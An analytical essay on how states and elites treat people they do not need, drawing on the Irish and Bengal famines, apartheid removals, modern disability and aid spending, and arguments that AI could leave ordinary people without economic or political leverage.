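The Gregory clause, named after the politician William Gregory, made evictions easier by denying relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre. The Irish Times' *Tenants evicted to avoid poor rates* describes vast numbers of smallholders in Tipperary surrendering their farms in October 1847 to qualify for relief. According to an account reproduced in Ask About Ireland's *Gregory Clause*, Gregory wanted to limit relief to the destitute and to find "an outlet for the redundant population". He proposed that landlords and local Poor Law boards help small tenants emigrate, and Parliament agreed without opposition.

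About a million people died in the famine and at least another million emigrated, out of a population of about eight and a half million. Estimates of the number evicted reach about half a million, and many of the dead had lost their homes first.

The landlords would have welcomed their tenants' departure, and some paid for it. They feared the cost of supporting the tenants, and many were close to bankruptcy themselves. A landlord could clear his estate, which looks like hostile exclusion, without hating anyone on it. The case therefore supports the idea that dependants come to seem a threat when the cost of supporting them is growing and falls on a few people.

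The government's motives were different. Charles Trevelyan, who directed relief from the Treasury, wrote in *The Irish Crisis* (1848) that posterity would trace to the famine the start of "a salutary revolution in the habits of a nation". He thought "Supreme Wisdom" had brought permanent good out of it, so he was not merely indifferent. He believed hardship would force the Irish to reform their economy, and this belief made it easier to withhold help.

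Even so, the government let others feed the Irish. Quakers ran soup kitchens, and the Treasury paid the freight on relief supplies from the United States. Some people in Britain also disagreed that Ireland had too many people. History Ireland's *The triumph of dogma* describes writers who wanted the state to take over uncultivated land so that the rural poor could reclaim and farm it. They thought the cottiers were surplus only because of who owned the land, much as Buchanan argued that a society's scheme of cooperation helps determine who can contribute to it.

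### Bengal's priority classes

In the late 1930s about 40 per cent of Bengal's cultivators owned less than two acres per family, according to Banglapedia's *Famine, 1943*, and many craftsmen, fishermen and labourers were also poor. They lived close to starvation even in ordinary years. They were useful because they grew and moved the province's food, but in 1943 officials judged usefulness by what people contributed to the war against Japan, whose army had taken Burma the year before. Workers in Calcutta produced more than half of India's war-related output. Some officials worried about food riots, but little in their decisions suggests that they saw hungry villagers as enemies.

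The Famine Inquiry Commission, which the Government of India appointed in 1944, described how Calcutta's workers got their food. Early in 1942 many shopkeepers fled the city, and the provincial government advised large employers to supply food to their own workers to keep them calm and at their posts. That August it told the Bengal Chamber of Commerce that food for the industrial area had a "very high priority". By December the Chamber's scheme was supplying 620,000 workers, about a million people including dependants. Other public and private employers supplied roughly 470,000 workers. Like the English farmers, these employers fed people whose departure would have hurt them.

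Late in 1942 a cyclone and crop disease ruined much of the main rice harvest. The Commission estimated that Bengal had enough rice for about 49 weeks of 1943. That sounds like a small shortage, but families who grew enough rice for themselves would keep a full year's supply. If they made up half the population, the weeks of supply left for everyone else would be

(49 − 26) × 2 = 46

An overall rice shortage of 6 per cent became a shortage of nearly 12 per cent for people who had to buy their rice. The price rose to five or six times its early 1942 level, and the poorest people could not afford it.

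District officers in Bengal reported distress from the first months of 1943. The provincial government did not ask them for details until June. It ordered relief in August and appointed a relief commissioner in late September. It never formally declared a famine, partly because it had been telling the public for some months that there was no shortage. When grain arrived from other provinces, much of it piled up in Calcutta until the army took over transport in November.

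During 1943 the government received 206,000 tons of food at Calcutta, kept 141,000 there and sent 65,000 to the districts. The Commission disagreed about how much this mattered. The majority argued that if Calcutta had received less, its employers would have bought more rice from the countryside and driven prices higher still. They blamed the government for failing to control supplies. Two members, Sir Manilal Nanavati and Mr Ramamurty, replied that the priority industries already held weeks of stocks, and that more food would certainly have relieved the districts. Nanavati added that the needs of Calcutta, and of big business in particular, had outweighed those of the villages, "consciously or unconsciously".

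In *Death and Disease in the Bengal Famine*, the Commission put the death toll at about 1.5 million. Registered deaths in 1943 exceeded the average by 688,846. The Commission raised this to about a million because many of the village watchmen who reported deaths had died or left, and then added the excess deaths for the first half of 1944. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda puts the toll at over two million in History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* (2010).

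The economist Amartya Sen made market failure the best-known explanation of the Bengal famine. He argued that Bengal had enough food for everybody, but that wartime speculation turned a minor shortfall into a disastrous shortage of rice on the market. Ó Gráda (2010), in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, looked for evidence of the hoards that this account seems to require. In August 1943 officials searched about 250,000 premises in and around Calcutta, and a confidential government memorandum concluded that they had found practically no hoards. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. Prices also fell less in early 1944 than they should have if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks.

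Part of Sen's case still holds, however. The harvest fell most in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths occurred in the east. When Ó Gráda compared 24 districts, the fall in farm output did not help explain the rise in deaths. The east normally imported rice, but wartime disruption stopped traders from moving enough of it there, so markets failed even if greedy hoarders were not the main reason.

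Ó Gráda puts most of the blame on the war cabinet in London, which could have sent food. On 31 July it offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait at Colombo for instructions. On 24 September it decided that it could not spare ships to bring grain to India before the next harvest. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, told his colleagues that the famine threatened military supplies and morale, and General Auchinleck wrote that food imports mattered at least as much as munitions. Both men appealed to the army's interests to get help for the villagers, presumably because they thought this argument was most likely to succeed.

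It is harder to decide how far racism influenced the cabinet. Amery wrote in his diary that Winston Churchill might be right to consider the starvation of "anyhow under-fed Bengalis" less serious than that of "sturdy Greeks", at least from the point of view of the war. In November Churchill responded to another plea for ships by complaining that Indians bred like rabbits and did nothing for the war. These remarks show contempt for Indians as well as a judgement about their usefulness to the war. Contempt may have made the cabinet more willing to believe that hoarding was the whole problem and that imports would therefore not help.

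Racism explains less about what happened inside Bengal, where officials took care to feed over a million Indian workers and their dependants. These workers differed from the people starving in the villages in their value to the war. Indian ministers, merchants and consumers also made decisions that left the villages short of food. The Commission wrote of enormous profits and of "much indifference in face of suffering". Wartime priorities therefore seem the best single explanation, as Ó Gráda concludes, but they only ranked people. How little the lowest-ranked received depended on how much their lives mattered to the people who set the priorities.

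Bengal also shows that blocked aid is not a reliable test of hostility, because an incompetent or embarrassed government can turn away aid without wishing anyone harm. In September 1943 the Government of India offered Bengal help in distributing food, and the provincial government replied that it did not need any. The Commission blamed the provincial government's failure to grasp the scale of the problem and its reluctance to ask outsiders for help.

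Villagers had few ways to make the government act. Wartime censors restricted the press, and the *Statesman*, Calcutta's leading English-language newspaper, followed the official line for months before it published photographs of the starving in August. Sen has argued that famines are unlikely in democracies because a free press and the threat of losing elections push governments to act. Ó Gráda reports that research by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess supports Sen's argument. They found that after independence, Indian states with more newspaper readers and more electoral accountability responded better to disasters.

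### People declared superfluous in South Africa

South Africa's white rulers wanted black workers but not their families or their votes. *A Survey of Race Relations, 1967* records the governing party's view that Africans were in "White" areas only for the work they performed. A government circular of the same year, quoted in Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals*, described Africans whom employers no longer wanted as "superfluous to the labor market". The term covered old people, the unfit, widows and women with dependent children. The government sent such people to the homelands, also called bantustans. It intended Africans to exercise political rights in these ten poor territories instead of in South Africa itself.

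The Surplus People Project, whose volunteers interviewed thousands of people in the homelands, calculated that the apartheid state moved 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1982, including about a million tenants evicted from white-owned farms. This is the best-known estimate, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of apartheid, cites it. It doesn't measure how many people died as a result of the removals, and it includes many people whose labour was still in demand. For example, officials destroyed some townships and moved the residents just inside a homeland's border, leaving them to travel a long way to the same jobs.

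The old people and widows whom the state removed were hardly dangerous themselves, but they belonged to a majority that white voters feared. The government stepped up removals in response to a mass movement against white rule. According to *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire*, it sent political "undesirables" to the same rural dumping grounds as the elderly and unemployed. The government wanted fewer black South Africans in the cities out of fear of them as a group, and it decided who could stay partly by how useful each person was.

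The state had to use a great deal of force to do this. Greenberg's *State against the market in South Africa, prelude to crisis* counts some 600,000 Africans forcibly removed from white areas in the 1970s and 4.5 million prosecutions under influx control, the laws that restricted where Africans could live and work. Police killed 69 people at Sharpeville in 1960 during a protest against the pass laws. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that many killings and acts of torture happened because people resisted daily life under apartheid.

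Once people had arrived in a homeland, the state mostly left them to fend for themselves. The Commission describes communities dumped without jobs. According to Apartheid Museum's *The homelands*, people could not make a living there, so many went back to the cities as migrant workers. It also reports that white farmers bought the land of those removed at very low prices. Overcoming Apartheid explains that the government wanted the homelands to become independent so that it would have no financial responsibility for their people's welfare. Meanwhile, it paid the homelands grants, which, according to the South African History Archive, also gave it firm political control.

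In this case, officials controlled people partly in order to neglect them. They spent money on trucks, police and courts so that they could stop spending it on pensions, housing and schools. The government was not purely indifferent, since it took the trouble to move people, and fear alone would have given it less reason to sort workers from non-workers.

Many of the people removed had relatives whose labour white employers still needed, which gave them an advantage over superfluous people in general. Workers could protect people without work through strikes and township protests. By the 1980s resistance to removals was widespread, and the government never carried out plans to move up to two million more people.

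### Wanted land and unwanted labour

Marxists often describe the unemployed as a labour reserve, which employers can draw on in good times and use in bad times to keep wages down. In *To Make Live or Let Die?*, the anthropologist Tania Li (2010) argues that this is no longer plausible for many people in rural Asia. Companies and governments have taken their land, but manufacturers have not offered them work. Li gives the example of highlanders in Sulawesi, Indonesia, who lost their land and are not helped by new factory jobs in China. She criticises the World Bank for assuming that farmers in every country would eventually find work in its cities.

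Li then asks who would keep such people alive, and why. Her title comes from Michel Foucault, who wrote that modern states try to "make live" by managing the health of whole populations, but can also "let die". Li complains that Foucault said little about why a government would support one part of its population and abandon another. She compares India, where campaigners for a right to food won public programmes that help the poor survive, with Indonesia, where the massacre of the organised left in 1965 destroyed the movement most likely to demand such programmes. Neither country's poor had become more useful to capital, so the difference came from politics.

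Her cases involve two separate wrongs. When a plantation company takes a hillside because it wants the land, the harm to the villagers is incidental. If they then go hungry and a government that could feed them does not, they suffer neglect. Different people may be responsible for each wrong, and stopping one would not stop the other. Secure land rights would protect villagers from the company but would not help a labourer who never had land. Food rations would keep the villagers and the labourer alive but would not return the hillside.

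The same distinction applies to the three historical cases.

| | Hostile exclusion | Incidental harm | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ireland** | Landlords expelled tenants to escape the poor rate | Landlords turned farms over to cattle | The government closed soup kitchens while people still needed them |
| **Bengal** | None clearly aimed at the starving | The authorities destroyed boats to keep them from the Japanese, and fishermen lost their living | Officials delayed relief, and the war cabinet withheld ships |
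| **South Africa** | The state expelled people from towns and farms | Farmers bought machines that replaced their tenants' labour | The state left people in the homelands without work or adequate support |

The categories sometimes overlap. A landlord who wanted both to raise cattle and to stop paying rates may not have known which motive mattered more. But in Ireland and South Africa, people who had little to fear from the poor as individuals still put effort into removing them, because the poor occupied something valuable or would cost money if they stayed. Starving villagers in Bengal occupied nothing that people in Calcutta wanted, and the table's hostility entry for Bengal is blank.

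### Counting the dead

The famines in Ireland and Bengal killed at least two and a half million people, and neglect played a large part in those deaths. Nazi Germany and its helpers murdered about six million Jews. Comparing such totals cannot show whether neglect or hostility has killed more people, because the answer depends on what counts as a death from neglect. To attribute a death to neglect, one has to say who could have prevented it and what that would have required. If every preventable death from poverty counts, including those from neglected diseases today, neglect must have killed far more people. The total is much smaller and much more disputed if it includes only deaths that a particular government could easily have prevented.

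Neglect does not explain all famine deaths either. In 1933 Soviet authorities stopped starving peasants from leaving Ukraine in search of food, which an indifferent government would not have done. Even in Ireland, a family could be evicted by a landlord, refused relief by an official and then killed by fever, so no one can divide the million deaths among these causes. All three cases here combine neglect with another kind of harm, including deliberate expulsion in two of them. Three cases are far too few to show how common such combinations are.

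These cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because so many people suffered, so they leave out unneeded people whom the powerful supported, such as the widows and disabled people on English poor relief. This makes neglect look more certain than it is. They also leave out quiet neglect, which makes it look rarer than it is, because deaths scattered over many years and places rarely lead to an official inquiry. Historians can also find more evidence of expulsion than of neglect, because governments have to issue orders to expel people but officials write nothing about a village they never think about.

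India's record shows how much the choice of cases matters. The Famine Inquiry Commission noted that India had escaped great famines for more than 40 years before 1943. Crops still failed, but officials followed a famine code that provided loans, free relief and paid work to people who could no longer buy food. These smaller famines attracted little notice because the measures worked. Bengal had an even worse rice harvest two years before the 1943 famine, but the usual relief prevented a famine that time. The rural poor had no more leverage in 1941 than in 1943, but there was more rice in store, trade still worked and the war had not yet reached Burma.

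## How are people without leverage treated today?

Budgets, charity accounts and laws record what people were prepared to give up, and unlike histories of famous famines, they cover ordinary years too.

### Severely disabled people

Public spending on disability is the best modern evidence for what Buchanan and Powell call the inclusivist anomaly, concern for people who neither threaten nor benefit anyone. OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, spend an average of about 2 per cent of national income on sickness and disability, but much of that goes to people who once worked and paid contributions. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme is a clearer test because it pays for care and equipment whether or not the recipient has ever worked. In the year to June 2025, it spent about A$46 billion on some 740,000 people, or roughly A$62,000 each.

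Votes and family ties explain part of this. In 2022 the Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated that 5.5 million Australians had a disability and 3 million were unpaid carers, in a population of about 26 million. Many of them campaigned for the scheme before Parliament created it in 2013. Australian law lets officials remove people from the electoral roll if they cannot understand voting, but these people often have parents who vote.

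Voters' concern for their own old age explains less of their support, since people who first apply to the scheme at 65 or over are not eligible. Younger voters may think of it as insurance against a car crash. But a healthy adult who supports care for people born with severe disabilities can't be insuring herself against that. She may be thinking of a child she could have, or she may simply believe that disabled strangers should live decently. The spending figures don't show which of these motives voters have.

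People with no family are a harder test of whether others care about those without leverage. Ann-Marie Smith, an Adelaide woman with cerebral palsy, died in April 2020 with severe pressure sores and malnutrition. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme was paying for six hours of care a day without making sure that anybody checked on her. Her carer had left her sitting in a cane chair for months, and hardly anyone else saw her. Her death caused public outrage and a court sent the carer to prison, so strangers evidently cared about her once they knew she existed.

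### Foreign strangers and stray dogs

People who give to foreign charities usually have no relatives among the recipients and want nothing from them. Some donors want status or tax relief, but they could get either by giving to a local hospital. According to the annual survey *Giving USA*, Americans gave $35.5 billion to international causes in 2024, or 6 per cent of the $592.5 billion they gave to charity. The World Bank estimated that migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries that year, mostly to their families. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the migrants live all over the world and many are far from rich. Even so, people probably send far more money abroad to relatives than to strangers.

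Animals have even less leverage than foreigners, but people have still passed laws to protect them. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters backed a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures. South Korea's parliament voted in January 2024 to end the dog-meat trade from 2027. However, the law tends to protect animals least where harming them is most profitable. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and the humane slaughter law in the United States does not cover chickens, which make up most of the animals slaughtered there.

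Stray cats and dogs are a better comparison with superfluous people than farm animals are, because hardly anyone profits from strays' suffering or needs their work. Farm animals are useful, so their treatment is closer to exploitation than to neglect. Shelter Animals Count, an American data project, estimated that 5.8 million cats and dogs entered shelters and rescue groups in 2024. People adopted about 4.2 million, and shelters killed about 607,000. This is much better than abandoning them all, but people adopt dogs partly for their company, and shelters killed many of the animals nobody chose.

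### Drugs for patients who cannot pay

Drug companies spend most of their research money on diseases for which patients, insurers or governments can pay for treatment. In 2023, about 1.5 billion people needed treatment or prevention for neglected tropical diseases, according to the World Health Organization. These diseases, which include sleeping sickness, river blindness and leprosy, mostly affect poor people.

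Patrice Trouiller and colleagues reported in 2002 that only 16 of 1,393 new drugs marketed between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. In *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases* (2013), Belen Pedrique and colleagues did a similar count for 2000 to 2011. Of 850 new products, including vaccines and new versions of old drugs, 37 were for neglected diseases. Only four of the 336 entirely new chemical compounds were for these diseases, three for malaria and one for diarrhoea, so their share of new compounds was still about 1 per cent.

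Progress since then has depended heavily on non-profit groups and old compounds. American regulators approved benznidazole for Chagas disease in 2017, moxidectin for river blindness in 2018 and fexinidazole for sleeping sickness in 2021. Doctors in Latin America had used benznidazole since the 1970s, and vets already used moxidectin. The non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative found fexinidazole among compounds that a company had abandoned.

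The drug eflornithine cures sleeping sickness, but its maker stopped producing it in the 1990s because the patients could not pay. In 2000 the compound came back on the market as a cream for women's facial hair. The following year, after pressure from Médecins Sans Frontières, Aventis agreed to donate the drug for sleeping sickness. The company had no wish to harm anyone, and helping was cheap, but it acted only after campaigners embarrassed it. Other companies have been more generous. Merck, for example, has given away ivermectin for river blindness since 1987.

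Governments can also make it profitable to develop drugs for neglected patients. Since 2007 the United States has rewarded the developers of some medicines for tropical diseases with a voucher for faster review of another drug, which they can use or sell, often for about $100 million. This gives the patients leverage without their doing anything, but only until Congress lets the programme lapse.

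### Need and interest in foreign aid

Research on foreign aid tests whether governments respond to need or to leverage. In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), Alberto Alesina and David Dollar compared the aid countries received with their poverty, policies, colonial history and voting at the United Nations. Strategic and political ties explained the pattern about as well as need and good policy did. A badly governed former colony could receive more than an equally poor, better governed country that had never been a colony. The Nordic countries gave more weight to poverty, while French aid followed colonial ties.

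Such ties might reflect friendship or long acquaintance as well as self-interest. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) isolated leverage better in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* Ten countries hold temporary two-year seats on the UN Security Council. American aid to a country rose by an average of 59 per cent while it held a seat, with larger increases in years of important diplomatic disputes, and then fell back. The rise coincided with the country's vote becoming more useful rather than its people becoming poorer.

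Later research found more concern for need. In *Need, Merit, or Self-Interest* (2011), Anke Hoeffler and Verity Outram attributed about half of the aid their model predicted to differences between donors, 36 per cent to recipients' need, and about 16 per cent to donors' self-interest. They concluded that earlier studies had overstated self-interest. In a 2017 article, Sarah Bermeo argued that donors increasingly promote development in countries whose poverty is most likely to affect them, for example through migration. If she is right, donors often have both motives for aiding the same countries, and a purely statistical division between need and self-interest can mislead.

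The clearest evidence for inattention comes from *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), in which Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters. The United States was less likely to send relief if a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or when other big stories filled the news. The Olympics don't change the victims' needs or their strategic value, so the victims lost help because Americans were paying attention to other news.

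Aid in 2025 reflected both donors' security interests and recipients' proximity. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the main donor countries and the European Union, although almost half came through a loan scheme. The least developed countries, with more than a billion people, together received $28.1 billion. Donors also counted as aid $23.0 billion spent on refugees within their own borders, compared with $15.5 billion of humanitarian assistance. Unlike people too poor to leave home, refugees who reach a rich country have legal claims on it and are hard to overlook.

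### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent, which accounted for three-quarters of the drop. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut theirs. In *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), the OECD expected a further fall of 6.9 per cent in 2026, more than the 5.8 per cent it had forecast two months earlier. Aid would have grown by 1.4 per cent if donors had kept it at the same share of their income. They cut it to spend the money on other things, including defence, or to reduce their deficits.

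The American cuts are harder to classify. The Trump administration was openly hostile to the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which it dissolved, but that doesn't establish hostility to the people the agency fed. AP's *What to know about USAID* quotes the State Department asking the rest of the world to "contribute more and share the burden", which fits neglect better than a wish to harm. But in 2025 the administration planned to destroy $9.7 million of contraceptives stored in Belgium, although charities had offered to pay for delivering them. Officials called the contraceptives abortifacients, so they seem to have objected to the product, but the women who went without it suffered as a result.

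Researchers have tried to estimate how many people the USAID cuts will kill. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2025) contains the best-known projection. It compares death rates in 133 countries and territories that received different amounts of USAID money, adjusts for other differences, and projects what would happen if the money stopped. Some of the same researchers published a study of aid from all donors in February 2026. The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, instead multiplied the dollars cut by an estimate of lives saved per dollar.

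| Projection | Assumed cut | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* study, 2025 | Nearly all USAID programmes end | 14.1 million by 2030 (range 8.5 to 19.7 million) |
| February 2026 study, milder case | Aid from all donors falls by 11 per cent a year | 9.4 million by 2030 (range 6.2 to 12.6 million) |
| February 2026 study, severe case | Much deeper cuts by all donors | 22.6 million by 2030 |
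| Center for Global Development | The measured fall in US spending | 0.5 to 1 million in a year |
| Center for Global Development | The measured fall in new US commitments | 0.67 to 1.6 million a year |

The first projection was based on a larger cut than the United States seems to have made. Davide Rasella, who coordinated the studies, says in Miolene (2026), *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade’s end*, that the government announced the end of 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, but that newer estimates put the reduction below 40 per cent.

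The method is also open to doubt. The *Lancet* study credited USAID with preventing about 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. Allowing for the aging of the population, about 160 million more people would have died if death rates had stayed at their 2001 level. One agency would therefore have been responsible for more than half of the improvement, which is hard to believe. Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) puts the total at only about 79 million, but it does not account for aging, and an older population has more deaths even if medicine does not get worse. The article also goes too far in calling the method mere correlation, since the study adjusted for income and health care, but no adjustment can guarantee that USAID's money caused the difference.

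The think tank's method is easier to check. The think tank estimates that American health aid saves a life for every $3,457 spent. Spending on this aid was $3.1 billion lower in 2025 than in 2024, which implies about 900,000 deaths. This assumes that officials cut effective and wasteful programmes alike and that nobody else filled the gap. Forecasts for single programmes were lower. Lauren Gilbert and Anna Gordon, writing for the magazine Asterisk, predicted 79,000 to 89,000 deaths from severe acute malnutrition in the first year.

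The Center for Global Development's *The Washington Post’s Optimistic Read on Aid Cuts Doesn’t Hold Up* (2026) judges, on very patchy evidence, that forecasts of hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths have probably not come true so far. Deaths from missed vaccinations may take years to appear. Deliveries of HIV drugs had mostly recovered, but the picture for malaria and humanitarian relief was much less clear. South Africa had paid for much of its own HIV treatment, and some health workers had kept working without pay. Congress and others had also pressed the administration to restore some programmes, even though people in poor countries have no votes in Congress.

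Deaths have followed the cuts. AP reporters documented deaths among children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia after programmes lost funding for food. A reliable total may never exist, partly because many of the workers who recorded deaths lost their jobs in the cuts.

### What it would cost to end extreme poverty

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), by Roshni Sahoo and colleagues, gives the best recent estimate of that cost. It defines extreme poverty as living on less than $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices. If officials knew exactly how far each household fell below that line, raising them all to it would cost only about 0.08 per cent of world income. But officials have to guess from signs such as what a house is made of, so some payments go to people who are not poor and others are larger than necessary.

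The team used surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people, to design payments based on such signs. Extrapolating to the rest of the world, they estimated that cutting extreme poverty to 1 per cent of the world's population would cost $304 billion a year. The first version of the paper (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) had data for only 23 countries but put the cost at a similar share of world income.

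That sum is 0.28 per cent of world income, or 28 cents in every $100. It is about 1.7 times all official aid in 2025 and nearly 11 times what the least developed countries received from the main donors and the EU. Since aid of $174.3 billion was 0.26 per cent of the donors' national income, that income was about $67 trillion. If the donors paid the whole bill on top of existing aid, they would spend

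(174.3 + 304) ÷ 67,000 = 0.71 per cent

of their income. Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden each gave at least that share in 2025, so a rich democracy can evidently afford it. The other donors together gave much less.

This suggests that most voters in rich countries give distant strangers a low weight, but how low depends on what they believe about aid. Suppose a donor earns $50,000 a year and a recipient lives on $500. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth less to someone in proportion to their income, which would make it worth 100 times as much to the recipient. By the rule that a person helps when *w* × *b* > *c*, the donor should give the dollar if she gives the recipient a weight above 0.01. If she thinks only a quarter of the money will do any good, she needs a weight above 0.04. If she also expects other donors to give 50 cents less for every dollar she gives,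 she needs a weight above 0.08. She could therefore refuse while caring several times more about the recipient than the simplest calculation implies.

Many American voters misunderstand foreign aid. In a 2025 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, respondents guessed on average that foreign aid took 26 per cent of the federal budget, when the true figure is about 1 per cent. The share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from 58 to 34 per cent once they heard the true figure. *The many tragedies of ending US aid* (Harford, 2025) notes that the average American voter did not know how many lives the aid was saving, or how cheaply. Such ignorance is close to neglect, since people rarely look up what it costs to help someone they never think about.

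Governments would also need to deliver the payments every year, including in countries at war, and fund them with new money instead of taking it from existing programmes. Sahoo and colleagues estimate what is technically feasible and leave aside whether politicians would accept it. They also think many poor countries could raise a meaningful share of the money themselves. The shortfall is therefore partly evidence of how rich and powerful people in those countries treat their poorer citizens.

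### When a disease reaches rich countries

If indifference keeps spending low, a threat to the people who hold the money should raise it. Ebola fits this prediction. Researchers reported in 2005 that an experimental vaccine had protected monkeys, but nobody paid for large human trials while the disease killed people only in occasional African outbreaks. In 2014 it spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and doctors diagnosed four cases in the United States. That December Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds. A trial in Guinea in 2015 found the vaccine highly effective.

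Fear also produced hostility. New Jersey officials confined Kaci Hickox, a nurse returning from Sierra Leone, to a tent, although she tested negative. Buchanan and Powell's model would lead us to expect this reaction to signs of disease, but it explains less well why the same fear also led to funding for treatment centres in Liberia. People who fear an infection can protect themselves either by shutting out those who might carry it or by curing them.

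The West African Ebola outbreak killed more than 11,000 people, far more than any earlier Ebola outbreak, so need grew along with the threat to rich countries. Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, is a better case for separating need from threat. It had been killing people in the Democratic Republic of Congo for decades when it spread through Europe and North America in 2022. American clinics soon gave more than a million doses of vaccine. Congo received its first delivery in September 2024, after hundreds of deaths in the previous year alone. Congo's own regulator had approved the vaccines only that June, so donors were not responsible for the whole delay, but the attention still went mainly to patients in rich countries.

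Donors also increased total aid quickly when they felt exposed to danger themselves. The OECD found that health spending during the COVID-19 pandemic raised aid by 15 per cent between 2019 and 2021. Aid to Ukraine then rose from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023. Because total aid grew, these increases were not simply money taken from the poorest.

An outbreak that threatens other countries does not always attract funding. Congo and Uganda had Ebola outbreaks in 2026, while the OECD was projecting that health aid would be 46.6 per cent lower than in 2024 for Congo and 53.5 per cent lower for Uganda. The OECD made these projections by applying donors' past spending patterns to their new budgets, so the figures may leave out emergency aid. RTVE's *Muertes, desnutrición y falta de medicamentos* (2026) reported in September that health workers in Congo were tracing fewer than half of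 Ebola patients' contacts. The United States has been negotiating health agreements that give it access to other countries' health data, which could help it detect outbreaks and protect Americans even if the patients go untreated.

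## What is predicted for people whom the owners of AI do not need?

Most people without leverage today are a minority in their own country or live far from anyone who could help them, but several writers now argue that AI could leave most of the human race without leverage. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money, usually as taxes or profits, and can affect who holds power by voting or threatening to revolt. A government funded by income tax gains when it builds a school, because educated people earn more. If AI and robots did nearly all the work, the government could be funded by taxes on the companies that owned them, and building the school would not raise its revenue.

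Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that rulers need people to carry out their orders. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse to obey or stand aside while someone overthrows him. Machines could take over this work too. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much being needed protects them, because nobody has seen a society that didn't need its people.

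The premise concerns only material reasons for supporting people. A state that loses those reasons might still support its citizens out of duty or affection, or might come to fear them. Predictions differ mainly in which motive would replace the material ones.

### How far can employers do without people?

Employers still need most workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. The exception was workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations that are highly exposed to AI. Their employment stood 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, young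 people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the others, which gives

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Roughly half the gap therefore comes from growth elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. The pattern weakens when they take education into account, some of it began before generative AI, and it is stronger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

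Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same trouble in unemployment figures for Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. They compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers because unemployment in this group always rises after graduation. The rate did not spike in 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either. Both studies could be right, since a graduate who fails to become a programmer may find other work.

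Evidence from other countries is similarly mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that in Germany the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell from about 279,000 to 239,000 after the third quarter of 2022, while total employment in those occupations grew. Eurofound, an EU agency, found that across the EU, hiring in the occupations that use AI most had slowed about equally for younger and older workers. In Canada, HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that youth hiring fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI.

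Governments also still depend on people for revenue. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes made up only 11.5 per cent of the average OECD member's tax revenue in 2022. They suggest tracking this sort of figure, because a state that was ceasing to need its citizens would get a growing share of its revenue from companies.

The American gap has arisen mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Drago and Laine had predicted that companies would begin this way, since a hiring freeze saves money without a public row over redundancies. A freeze could also make neglect easier, because managers don't have to face the graduates they never hired the way they would have to face colleagues they dismissed. If working together makes people care about one another, those who never start work will have fewer people who care what happens to them.

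### Neglect as the expected outcome

Drago and Laine expect neglect unless people deliberately change the incentives. Companies would stop hiring, and states would cut spending on education and welfare because it no longer paid. A state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind rivals that let those companies reinvest the money. Most people would then depend on charity, if anyone offered it. Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by saying that parents would have no wages to pay for teachers, and the state would have no financial reason to pay for them.

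Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they still seem to overstate the importance of financial return. Rich countries spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work again. But pensioners vote, which is the second reason Drago and Laine give for the powerful to care about people. The argument therefore depends largely on whether votes would still constrain governments after most labour had lost its value. A government with automated police could ignore an election more safely than one whose officers have parents and children among the voters. Nobody has yet observed a democracy whose electorate was economically superfluous, so the question cannot be settled from historical evidence.

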